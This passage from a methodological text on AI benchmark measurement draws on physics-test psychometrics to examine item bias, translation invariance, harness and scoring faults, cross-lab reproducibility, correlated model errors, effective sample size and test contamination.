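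Every average meets the usual cutoffs, in a new language and a different school system. The KR-20 of 0.90 among the physics students matches what Lasry and colleagues found at the first sitting in Montreal. The post-course figures are harder to interpret because the test was voluntary and only 254 students took it, compared with 413 before the courses. If weaker students were more likely to stay away, that would explain part of the rise in the averages.

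To some extent, the same questions also prove hard or easy in different samples. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* collects earlier results from American students. Fewer than 20% answered question 26 correctly in a class of 2,800 at one university, in a pooled sample of 4,500 from several institutions, and among the girls in a sample of 4,775 high-school students. More than 80% answered question 6 correctly at that university and among the high-school boys, and in Norway it was among the questions too easy to discriminate well. The exact shares differ, though, and in the pooled sample no question exceeded 80%.

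Physicists most want the comparison between teaching methods to replicate. In *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, Hake (1998) collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students, who had taken the FCI or its forerunner. He measured the share of the possible improvement that each class achieved, so a class that rose from 40% to 70% achieved half. The 14 traditional courses averaged 23%, and the 48 courses with interactive teaching averaged 48%. Hake warned that teachers with good results were more likely to send them in. In the later analysis that PhysPort cites, the averages were 22% and 39%. The traditional average hardly changed, while the advantage of interactive teaching shrank from 25 points to 17 but remained large.

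### When a question favours one group

Two classes of equal ability can get different scores if some questions suit one class better. Measurement invariance means that examinees of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A question that violates this condition shows differential item functioning.

A simple comparison of averages can't detect this, because the groups may really differ in ability. The Mantel-Haenszel method therefore compares only students with the same total score. For each score, count the men and women who answered the question correctly and incorrectly, and let *n* be the number of students with that score. Then add up over all the scores:

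α = Σ(men right × women wrong / *n*) / Σ(men wrong × women right / *n*).

If α is 1, the question is fair by this measure. The Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, converts α to Δ = −2.35 × ln α. It treats Δ values between −1 and 1 as negligible and values of at least 1.5 in either direction as large. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 20 of 50 women with the same total score answer correctly. Then α is (60 × 30) / (40 × 20), or 2.25, and Δ is −1.9, a large advantage for men.

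*Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* applied this and related methods to three samples from four American universities, with 5,391 students tested before their courses and 5,769 after. Six of the 30 questions were substantially unfair to women and two to men. Removing the unfair questions halved the gap between men's and women's scores in the main sample, partly because most of those questions favoured men. The paper argues that standard checks would have caught several of them if the developers had analysed men and women separately. Much of the FCI data comes from calculus-based courses, where often at least 75% of students are men, so a question that works badly for women can look sound in the class as a whole.

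Question 23 showed bias most consistently in the earlier studies, while other questions showed it in one study and not the next. It had a large bias against women in a sample of 520 students and the largest effect of any question in the high-school sample. Results on this question and three others also changed when researchers replaced the settings with ones they thought more familiar to women.

These methods only detect questions that are unfair relative to the rest of the test. They treat students with equal total scores as equally able, even though unfair questions count towards those totals. If all 30 questions favoured men to the same degree, the methods would flag none of them.

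### Translated questions

AI benchmarks can be tested for invariance similarly by translating them, because the same models can answer the same questions in each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. It fitted separate response curves for each language, using 102 models for the mathematics problems and 103 for MMLU, and compared the curves.

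Question difficulties correlated moderately between languages, averaging about 0.5 across language pairs on both benchmarks. The slopes, which measure how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, correlated at only about 0.10. How well a question discriminates in English is therefore a poor predictor of how well its translation will discriminate in Japanese.

Low agreement could mean that the slopes were badly estimated. For the mathematics problems, the split-half check described earlier implies a reliability of about 0.76 for the slopes. Dividing the observed correlation between languages, 0.10, by that reliability gives an estimate of 0.13 for the correlation without estimation error. Estimation error therefore explains little of the disagreement in mathematics. It could explain more of the disagreement on MMLU, which the check didn't cover and where each curve came from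 a set of only 67 questions on average.

The difference matters for anyone who shortens a benchmark. When the study chose half of the MMLU questions by difficulty alone and used the same half in another language, the ranking of unseen models on that half correlated at 0.88 with their ranking on all the questions. Choosing the questions by both difficulty and slope lowered the correlation to 0.78.

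The study also looked for differential item functioning. It put each language on the same scale as English using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank had varied least, then measured how far the difficulty of each remaining question shifted. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions shifted significantly. The mean shift on MMLU was 1.5 units. After allowing for the overall difficulty of the language, a shift of that size would change a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% in English to 18% or 82% in translation.

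For MMLU, between 21% and 27% of questions shifted in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69% shifted in Swahili. The study treats these shifts as faults in particular questions, which better translations might fix. That seems plausible for the five languages with low rates. The Swahili result also has a simpler possible explanation. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and many may have been close to guessing in Swahili. Easy and hard questions would then become almost equally hard, so most would appear to shift even with better translations.

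### The same model at 75.8% and 21.1%

A model's score can change even more when the questions stay exactly the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* gives the details of the four set-ups mentioned at the start, which used one set of weights and 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Prompt | Solved examples in the prompt | How the harness found the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | 0 | Read the letter in the written reply | 77.20% |
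| Chat format | 5 | Read the letter in the written reply | 75.20% |
| Plain text | 5 | Compared the probabilities of the options | 75.80% |
| Chat format | Not stated | Compared the probabilities of the letters at the first position | 21.10% |

The fault in the last row comes from combining a chat format with scoring at the first token of the reply. A plain prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter, and it makes sense to compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point. A chat format wraps the question in markers and opens the model's turn. The reply may then begin with "The correct answer is" or a marker that introduces reasoning, with the letter coming later, but the harness still compared the probabilities at the first position.

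The usual formula hides this problem because it rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 98% at the first position and gives A, B, C and D only 0.04%, 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.01%. After rescaling, A has 50%, and the harness records it as a clear choice. These small probabilities may have nothing to do with the question. The resulting 21.1% is slightly below the 25% expected from blind guessing, which could happen if the harness kept picking a letter that was seldom correct. A laboratory can check for this problem by adding up the four probabilities before rescaling. If the total is tiny, it is reading the wrong position.

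The same fault can also cause errors much smaller than 55 points, which are harder to notice. In the book's comparisons on other models, reading the first position lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. With these errors, three models that should all score 75% would score about 19%, 62% and 73%. A reader would probably question the first score but might take the gap between the other two for a real difference in ability.

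### Examples, length limits and answer extraction

Other parts of the set-up can matter nearly as much. In another experiment, *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 MMLU questions, with the same five solved examples before each question, and compared five orders of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the original order gave the lowest score. Five orders on one model can't show how large the effect usually is, but they show that a description of the test is incomplete without the order of the examples.

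A harness also limits how many tokens a model may produce. On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, the same model scored as follows:

| Limit in tokens | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A token limit that suits one model can be too short for another that writes longer reasoning. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, a limit of 256 tokens left no room for an answer and accuracy was 8.4%. The share of replies that reached the limit is therefore worth publishing with the score. Once almost all replies finish, a higher limit changes little. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only 7 of the 1,319 answers.

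The score also depends on how the software finds the answer in the model's reply. The book reports three scores for the same saved replies: 90.4% when the software took the last number in each reply, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched for phrases such as "the answer is". The phrase search scored lowest because it often picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem by limiting the possible answers, but a simple search can still pick the wrong option when a reply discusses B and C before choosing C.

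### Does the inference software matter?

Two laboratories may agree on all of this and still run the model with different inference software, the programs that load its weights and compute its replies. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using five of these programs. Two are standard ways of calling a Hugging Face library, and the others are LangChain, vLLM and Ollama. The main comparison used temperature zero, which removes random sampling.

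The two Hugging Face programs gave identical results. With the others, the effect depended on the model. For the Llama model, scores differed from the Hugging Face baseline by an average of 4.9 points with LangChain, 5.5 with Ollama and 0.1 with vLLM. For the Gemma model, no program changed scores by an average of more than 1 point. For the Qwen model, the largest difference was 2.5 points, with vLLM. LangChain ran the same computation on the same weights as the baseline, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute its effect to how it prepares prompts. Ollama used its own converted copy of the weights, which may also have affected its scores.

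Masoudian and colleagues attribute the difference between vLLM and the baseline on Qwen to rounding, but their list of default settings suggests another cause, the repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. For Qwen, the penalty defaults to 1.1 in the Hugging Face programs and 1.0, which means no penalty, in vLLM. For Llama and Gemma, it defaults to 1.0 in both. They do not report fixing the penalty for this comparison. If it stayed at its default, vLLM would be expected to differ from the baseline on Qwen and agree with it on Llama and Gemma, which is what happened.

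Default settings made the differences larger. For the same model and benchmark, the variance between programs was 0.00074 in the controlled comparison and 0.00190 when each program used its own defaults, which correspond to standard deviations of about 2.7 and 4.4 points. By default, vLLM limits output to 16 new tokens, the Hugging Face programs limit it to 20, and Ollama sets no limit. On the mathematics problems in the table above, accuracy would have been 1.4% with a limit of 16 tokens.

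As with repeated runs, average scores hide many changes in individual answers. Masoudian and colleagues called a difference severe if more than 5% of the questions switched between right and wrong. On MMLU, differences were severe in 14 of the 16 combinations of program and settings for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma. These models are very small, and larger ones may vary less. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five programs. The same study found that only about 36% of papers whose researchers ran models locally without releasing their code named the program.

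### When other researchers test the same model

Experiments that change one setting at a time show what can make scores differ, but few studies have compared results between research groups to see how often scores agree in practice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its results with those of the public HELM leaderboard on 14 shared benchmarks. The mean correlation between the two rankings of the models was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, which were sensitive to the format of the answer.

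These correlations rest on only three models. With so few, and without ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two adjacent models lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

The contrast between 0.74 and 0.25 also results partly from how the benchmarks were classified. Eight of the benchmarks take free answers, and Desai and colleagues classed four of these as format-sensitive because the models' order on them differed from HELM's. Any such difference limits the correlation to at most 0.5. The other four free-answer benchmarks reproduced HELM's order, apart from one tie, so their correlations must average about 0.97. For all ten retained benchmarks to average 0.74, the six multiple-choice ones must have averaged only about 0.59.

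The multiple-choice scores were usually closer than this suggests, with a typical difference of 7 points on the median benchmark. But on one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.6% in the new test and 85.1% on HELM. HELM had tested the original versions of two Llama models, while Desai and colleagues tested versions trained for conversation. For two of the three models, then, the comparison can't separate the effect of the laboratory from the effect of the model version.

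Desai and colleagues did find clear formatting faults on the four excluded benchmarks. HELM's prompts include solved examples that show a model how to answer briefly, and HELM limits answers to 25 tokens on several benchmarks. Without the examples, some models used up those tokens on an introduction. On one benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter model produced no answer the software could score. Another benchmark asked for a single-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a route with two directions, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52 questions.

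A comparison in *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an ordinary replication. While developing diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in varying order, Xue and colleagues tested four models from other groups under the same set-up. In 18 comparisons with the scores those groups had published, the median difference was about 2 points. On MMLU, the three differences were 0.0, 0.2 and 2.0 points. Two programming scores were about 13 points lower than the published ones. For one of these, the model's developers had used a version of the benchmark with 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used one with 500.

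The developers' figures were higher in 12 of the 17 cases where the two scores differed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to them about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that developers get higher scores for their own models. A developer knows which settings suit its own model, while an outside group using one set-up for every model usually does not.

### Who supplied the scores in a release table?

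Tables that accompany a new model often combine scores from several laboratories. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its announcement compared them with other leading models in one table. R&D World (2026) published a similar comparison with its sources listed. The Claude scores come from Anthropic's own reports, and the GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI's launch materials.

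On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5 scored 88.0, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4. The GPT-5.5 score is marked "with Codex CLI", which is OpenAI's software for running a coding agent. The table therefore compares models that were run with different tools and in different laboratories. According to a note, changes to the harness also affect some of the other comparisons. Such tools matter less on multiple-choice questions, but the amount of reasoning, the prompt and the number of runs still matter, and readers need to know them for each score.

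Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, but their scores differ by 3.7 points because a safety classifier in Fable 5 can interrupt a task and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or Anthropic's system sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

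Some AI products send different questions to different models, whereas the same student answers every question on a physics test. A second laboratory could therefore copy every published setting and still get a different score for such a product. These scores can be good measurements of the product that customers use, but not of the underlying weights.

### Testing several models at several sites

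To find out how much the laboratory affects the score, several laboratories would each have to test the same models on the same questions more than once. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is the standard way to analyse such a design. It divides measurement error, which classical test theory treats as a single quantity, into parts with different causes.

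Here are invented scores for three models at three sites, each averaged over so many questions and runs that random variation is negligible:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81 | 77 | 79 | 79 |
| Model B | 76 | 72 | 80 | 76 |
| Model C | 71 | 67 | 72 | 70 |
| Average | 76 | 72 | 77 | 75 |

Site 2 gives lower scores than site 1 but keeps every gap between models the same. Site 3 reverses the order of A and B. The analysis separates these two effects:

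1. Predict each score from the averages of its model and site. For model A at site 1, this gives 79 + 76 − 75 = 80, which is 1 point too low. The squares of the nine errors add up to 12. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives a variance of 3 for the interaction between models and sites.
2. The three model averages have a variance of 21. Averaging over three sites leaves a third of the interaction in them, so the variance between models is 21 − 1 = 20.
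3. The three site averages have a variance of 7, so by the same reasoning the variance between sites is 7 − 1 = 6.

If all the models are tested at one site, the differences between sites cancel and only the interaction between model and site counts as error. The coefficient that corresponds to reliability is then 20 / (20 + 3), or 0.87. If each score comes from a different site, as may happen in a release table, the differences between sites also count as error, and the coefficient falls to 20 / (20 + 6 + 3), or 0.69. Testing every model at all three sites and averaging the scores raises the coefficient to 20 / (20 + 1), or 0.95.

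The coefficient is much lower for closely matched models. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example of leading models, the variance between them is 2.25. The coefficient is then 0.43 if all the models are tested at one site and 0.20 if each is tested at a different site.

A full study would keep the individual questions and runs instead of averaging over them. Each source of variance has a different meaning:

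| Source of variance | What a large value would show |
|---|---|
| Models | The models differ consistently across sites and questions |
| Sites | Some sites give every model higher scores |
| Questions | Some questions are harder for every model |
| Models × sites | A set-up favours particular models, so rankings depend on the laboratory |
| Models × questions | Models succeed on different questions, so another set could change the ranking |
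| Sites × questions | Some sites mishandle certain questions for every model, for example by omitting a chart |
| Models × sites × questions | A change of set-up alters which questions a particular model gets right |
| Runs | A model's answers vary when nothing else changes |

Runs belong to one model at one site, since the third run in one laboratory has nothing in common with the third run in another. When all models take the same *Q* questions, *R* times each at the same *S* sites, the error variance in comparing them is

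(models × sites) / *S* + (models × questions) / *Q* + (models × sites × questions) / (*S* × *Q*) + runs / (*S* × *Q* × *R*).

The first term isn't divided by the number of questions or runs, so a laboratory working alone wouldn't reduce that error even with 14,000 questions and a hundred runs.

Experiments suggest that this term can be large. Reading the wrong position lowered three models' scores by 56, 12.6 and 1.6 points, and LangChain changed Llama's scores by 4.9 points but Gemma's by only 0.2. These are interactions between the model and the set-up, so no fixed correction for a laboratory could remove them. But most of these models are small, and the set-ups were chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the experiments don't show how much competent laboratories differ on the strongest models.

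Three sites would be enough to reveal a serious disagreement but not to measure how much sites usually differ. If site effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three sites runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. The sites also have to be independent. If they all download the same harness and keep its defaults, they will agree even when the harness is wrong. When independent sites disagree, they can find the cause by exchanging one part of the evaluation at a time, starting with the model's saved replies. If two sites score the same replies differently, the fault is in the scoring, and they don't need to run the model again.

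### Identical settings or each model's best?

Laboratories that want comparable scores could agree to use the same prompt, token limit and scoring method for every model. Developers could then no longer choose settings that favour their own models. But identical settings put a model at a disadvantage if it is unused to the format. When Xue and colleagues tested models with a common set-up, one scored 44.5% on a set of programming problems, compared with the 57.9% its developers had reported. Poor English similarly lowered the score of one graduate student who took the FCI. Unfamiliarity with a prompt format is an equally irrelevant obstacle in a benchmark meant to measure medical knowledge.

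The alternative is to test each model with the settings that suit it best, but this favours models for which more settings have been tried. Suppose five settings are equally good and a laboratory tries each of them once on a benchmark with 198 questions. If randomness in the model's answers gives each score a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the example in the previous section, the best of the five scores will on average be 1.9 points too high. A laboratory that tries five settings for its own model and one for a rival's therefore gives its own model an average advantage of 1.9 points, even if the two models are equally good. The best settings may also be the most expensive, for example if they involve much longer reasoning.

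Both problems become smaller if developers choose their settings on practice questions, with the same number of attempts and the same cost limit, and someone else then runs the real test. The tester can run each model twice, once with common settings and once with the developer's own. If the models rank in the same order both times, the choice of settings hardly matters for that comparison. If the order changes, the right ranking depends on the user. A company that will spend months refining its own prompts for a model should look at the results with the developer's settings, while one that plans to switch between models behind a single fixed prompt should look at the results with the common settings.

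## Are models independent examinees who have not seen the questions?

The statistics in the earlier sections were developed for testing people, and they rely on assumptions about the examinees. There should be many examinees from a definable population, and one examinee's answers should not depend on another's. Each score should belong to one identifiable examinee who makes an ordinary effort and has not seen the questions before. Students meet these conditions only roughly, and models violate them in other ways, some of which make a benchmark's statistics look better than they should.

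### How large is the sample, and of what?

Question statistics for human tests usually come from thousands or tens of thousands of people, as Truong and colleagues point out, while many benchmarks have results from fewer than 100 models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, an archive with 10.7 million answers to more than 160,000 questions. Those answers come from only 444 models, with between 11 and 252 models per dataset.

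The population is also hard to define. Statistics for the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) describe students in introductory college physics courses, and next year's students will probably be similar. A leaderboard contains whichever models people submitted or paid to test, and next year's models will be stronger. An item difficulty of 0.6 therefore describes one list of models at one time. Truong and colleagues recommend updating the list every quarter.

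Models may also differ too little from one another. Some researchers use language models to simulate students when trying out exam questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that the models' results tend to fall within a narrow range, which makes estimates of difficulty unreliable. The estimates are least reliable for easy questions, because nearly every simulated student answers them correctly.

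Physicists often use convenience samples too, such as the Montreal volunteers who took the FCI twice. They can repeat such a study with a thousand new students, but nobody can obtain a thousand more independently developed models.

### Eighty models that count as eighteen

Models from one family are not independent examinees. They may start from the same weights, or one may have learned from another's output, so a mistake in the original can reappear in the rest. Models from different families can also share mistakes when their developers train them on the same web pages.

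Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that contain such groups. Suppose *N* examinees form groups of *m*. On any one question, the answers of two members of a group correlate at ρ, and answers from different groups are unrelated. The number of right answers in one group then has a variance of *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ, in units of the variance of a single answer, because the group contains *m* answers and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Independent examinees would give a variance of *m*. The groups therefore multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, and the sample is worth only

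effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If 80 models come from ten families of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, the formula gives 80 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 80 / 4.5, or about 18 independent models. If half of the models answer a question correctly, the standard error of its item difficulty is 12 percentage points, instead of the 6 that 80 independent models would give. A correlation between two questions loses less precision, because similarity within families affects it only when the similarity occurs on both questions. The formula then gives 80 / (1 + 7 × 0.5²) = 80 / 2.75, or about 29 independent models.

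Adding 80 more models from the same ten families would raise the effective number of models from 18 to 19, and adding more from those families could never raise it above 20. Eighty models from 40 families, with two models in each, would have an effective number of 53.

The same formula applies to questions that resemble one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule. Models tend to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong, with a correlation of about 0.9. The benchmark therefore provides only as much statistical information as about 130 independent questions, roughly a fortieth of the number it contains.

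Truong and colleagues tested how their search for faulty questions depends on the sample of models. They used answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems from 90 models, developed by 18 organisations, and measured what share of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty. As they added models in random order, the share rose and varied less between repetitions. It also rose when they added all the models from one organisation at a time, and when they included larger or more recent models. They recommend using 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten organisations.

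Most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of models, because adding organisations or raising the limit on size or date also added models. A better test would hold the number of models fixed, at 40 for example, and vary only the number of organisations they came from. The calculation above gives a separate reason to want many organisations, but the threshold of ten is based on one benchmark.

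Another approach is to remove near-duplicate models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models so that no two models' right-or-wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so the sample still contained some very similar models.

Students form groups too, because classmates share a teacher. Wells's students rarely chose the truck distractor on the FCI after their course, while most students in regular Arizona classes still did. But physicists have tested enough students to make up for this. If answers correlated at 0.1 within classes, the 31,000 students in the 450 classes that PhysPort cites would still be equivalent to about 4,000 independent students.

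### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

The example assumes that different families are unrelated. Several studies have measured how strongly two models' errors correlate across a test's questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers.

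| Study | Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixture of four easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Better of two answers, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Model family makes little difference in these results, and the three most similar pairs in Kohli's study each combined models from different companies. The average correlation between Kohli's nine models was 0.391, so together they provide only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes on the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

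Nine models may still be worth more than two examinees in an analysis of questions, because even strangers tend to fail together on hard questions. Suppose that half of a test's questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The errors of two students of equal ability who have never met will correlate at 0.09 / 0.24, or 0.375, which is close to Kohli's average for models. Kohli's study found the same effect in people. Ten answers per question, drawn at random from those of 100 people, counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

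The correlation across families can serve as a rough measure of this shared difficulty. The family resemblance that remains is

ρ = (same family − different families) / (1 − different families).

This gives 0.13 and 0.04 for Chen's two tests and 0.08 for Kohli's. The 80 models in the example would count as 42 independent models at 0.13 and 64 at 0.04, instead of 18. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore too high for a sample of clearly different models, though it may be realistic for a public leaderboard with many slightly modified copies of the same model.

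But the correlation across families may reflect more than difficulty. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested this with 18 models from six families and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. For every pair of models, they estimated each question's difficulty from how many of the other 16 models failed it. They then calculated how often the pair should fail together if only difficulty linked their failures. Some pairs, both within and across families, failed together significantly more often than that.

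Sixteen models give only a rough estimate of difficulty, and any difficulty the estimate misses will look like a shared weakness. Kuai and colleagues mention shared training data and distillation (training one model on another's output) as possible causes, but their method can't identify the cause.

Models that miss the same question also tend to choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the MMLU answers of 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each chose at random among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection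 between them. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% there, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Random guessing among the distractors is too low a baseline for agreement, because some distractors are much more popular than others. Before their course, 73% of regular Arizona students chose the same distractor on the truck question. Two randomly chosen students who missed that question would therefore pick the same wrong answer at least 53% of the time, even without any contact. Kuai and colleagues allowed for this by estimating each distractor's popularity from the other models' answers. They still found more agreement than expected among some leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

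Faulty answer keys could explain some of the agreement among accurate models. If the key is wrong, capable models will agree on the option that is actually right, and their answers will be counted as a shared error.

Dependence between models also varies with the task and with which models are compared. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models had a correlation of 0.07 with those of models with downloadable weights. Kohli found that Claude and Gemini models were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), their correlation was 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A laboratory therefore has to use its own benchmark to measure how dependent the models are on each other.

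The population of interest determines whether a weakness shared by all models counts as dependence. If a laboratory wants to know how hard a question is for today's language models, the shared weakness is part of the difficulty, and testing more models will give a better estimate of it. But if the laboratory wants to predict how hard the question will be for differently built models in two years, the shared weakness biases the prediction, and testing more of today's models will not remove that bias.

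People's errors are also correlated, though usually less than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' errors in forecasting events correlated at 0.77 on average, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### Who earned the score?

Each row of a response matrix should belong to one examinee, but one model name can cover several. A company can update the weights or the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) without changing the name. The person running the test may also choose how long the model reasons and whether it can search the web or run code. The point of access matters too, since a GPT-5.3 model repeated its answers less consistently through the chatbot than through the programming interface.

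Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat a score as depending jointly on the model, the harness, the effort allowed in getting an answer, the questions sampled and any earlier exposure to them. Two coders checked 41 documents from AI organisations and evaluation papers. Only 13% reported the effort allowed, such as the number of attempts or the amount of reasoning. The coders often disagreed, so this percentage is approximate.

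When it is unclear what counts as one model, the response matrix can split one model across several rows or merge several models into one row. If a leaderboard lists the same weights at four levels of reasoning effort, the four rows are far from independent, and an analyst should treat them as a family. If a leaderboard combines answers from several versions under one name, the resulting row doesn't describe any model that people can actually use.

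OpenEval's format stores the model's configuration, its tools and the exact input with every answer. But outsiders can't confirm that a closed commercial model's weights stayed the same. They can repeat a fixed set of questions from time to time, which would reveal a large change but could miss a small one.

### Studying and seeing the answers

A student who has learned mechanics, and can solve problems that aren't on the test, can get the same score as one who saw the answer key and may have learned only those answers. An examiner can't tell them apart by score alone, but can at least keep the questions secret. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are public, and outsiders usually can't inspect that text.

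Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which an answer can reach a model:

| Type | What the model has met | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, perhaps reworded or translated | Keeping the questions private |
| Derivative | The source of the question, such as the published case report behind a medical question | Checking sources, or asking questions that combine several |
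| Temporal | A later event that revealed the answer | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions built on the same pattern | Changing names and numbers and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer itself, found during the test, for example by searching the web | Isolating the model and reading the record of what it did |

Keeping the questions private prevents only the first type. The second and fourth types also show that whether earlier exposure counts as contamination or studying depends on what the score is supposed to mean. A doctor who remembers a published case has studied, and a student who practises on past papers has done what teachers recommend. Both have an unfair advantage only if the test is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Angulo and colleagues similarly define earlier exposure as contamination when it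 lets a model reach the score through something other than the claimed ability.

Contamination can raise a benchmark's reliability, as measured by KR-20. Suppose many equally able models take a test of 100 questions, and each has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. Their scores differ only by luck, so KR-20 is about 0. Now suppose half of the models have memorised the answers to the same 50 questions. Their expected score rises to 80% while the others' stays at 60%, and this consistent difference raises KR-20 to about 0.84.

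1. The gap between the two groups adds 10², or 100, to the variance of the total scores. Luck contributes 24 for the other models and 12 for those that memorised answers, an average of 18. The total variance is 118.
2. Across all the models, 80% answer each leaked question correctly and 60% answer each of the others. The variances of the single questions add up to 50 × 0.16 + 50 × 0.24, or 20.
3. KR-20 is therefore 100/99 × (1 − 20/118), or 0.84.

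This exceeds the usual minimum for assessing individuals, although the test now measures only which models were exposed to the answers. The question statistics are just as misleading, because the leaked questions have a discrimination index of about 0.4 and the clean ones about 0.1. A developer who kept the most discriminating questions would therefore keep the leaked ones. Retesting would not reveal the problem either. If every model had memorised the same 50 questions, however, those questions would not discriminate between models at all.

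### How researchers look for leaked questions

Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with a benchmark, but these searches often miss reworded questions, according to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026). Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. Outsiders usually cannot access the training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

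The most direct sign that a model has seen a test is that it can recite the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. A question counted as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a multiple-choice science benchmark), 34.6% of GPQA-Main and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main and less than 0.1% of MMLU.

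Such exact recitation is hard to explain without exposure to the test. WinoGrande is an exception because its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one by altering the other. All four models produced matches for 13% to 14% of its questions. Finding no matches is much weaker evidence that a model has not seen the test, because the model may have memorised answers without reciting the questions exactly.

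Estimating how much a leak raised the score is harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every recited question as wrong, which lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models. The other three lost 1.3 to 5.0 points. This is a worst case, since ERNIE might have answered many of the recited questions correctly without the leak.

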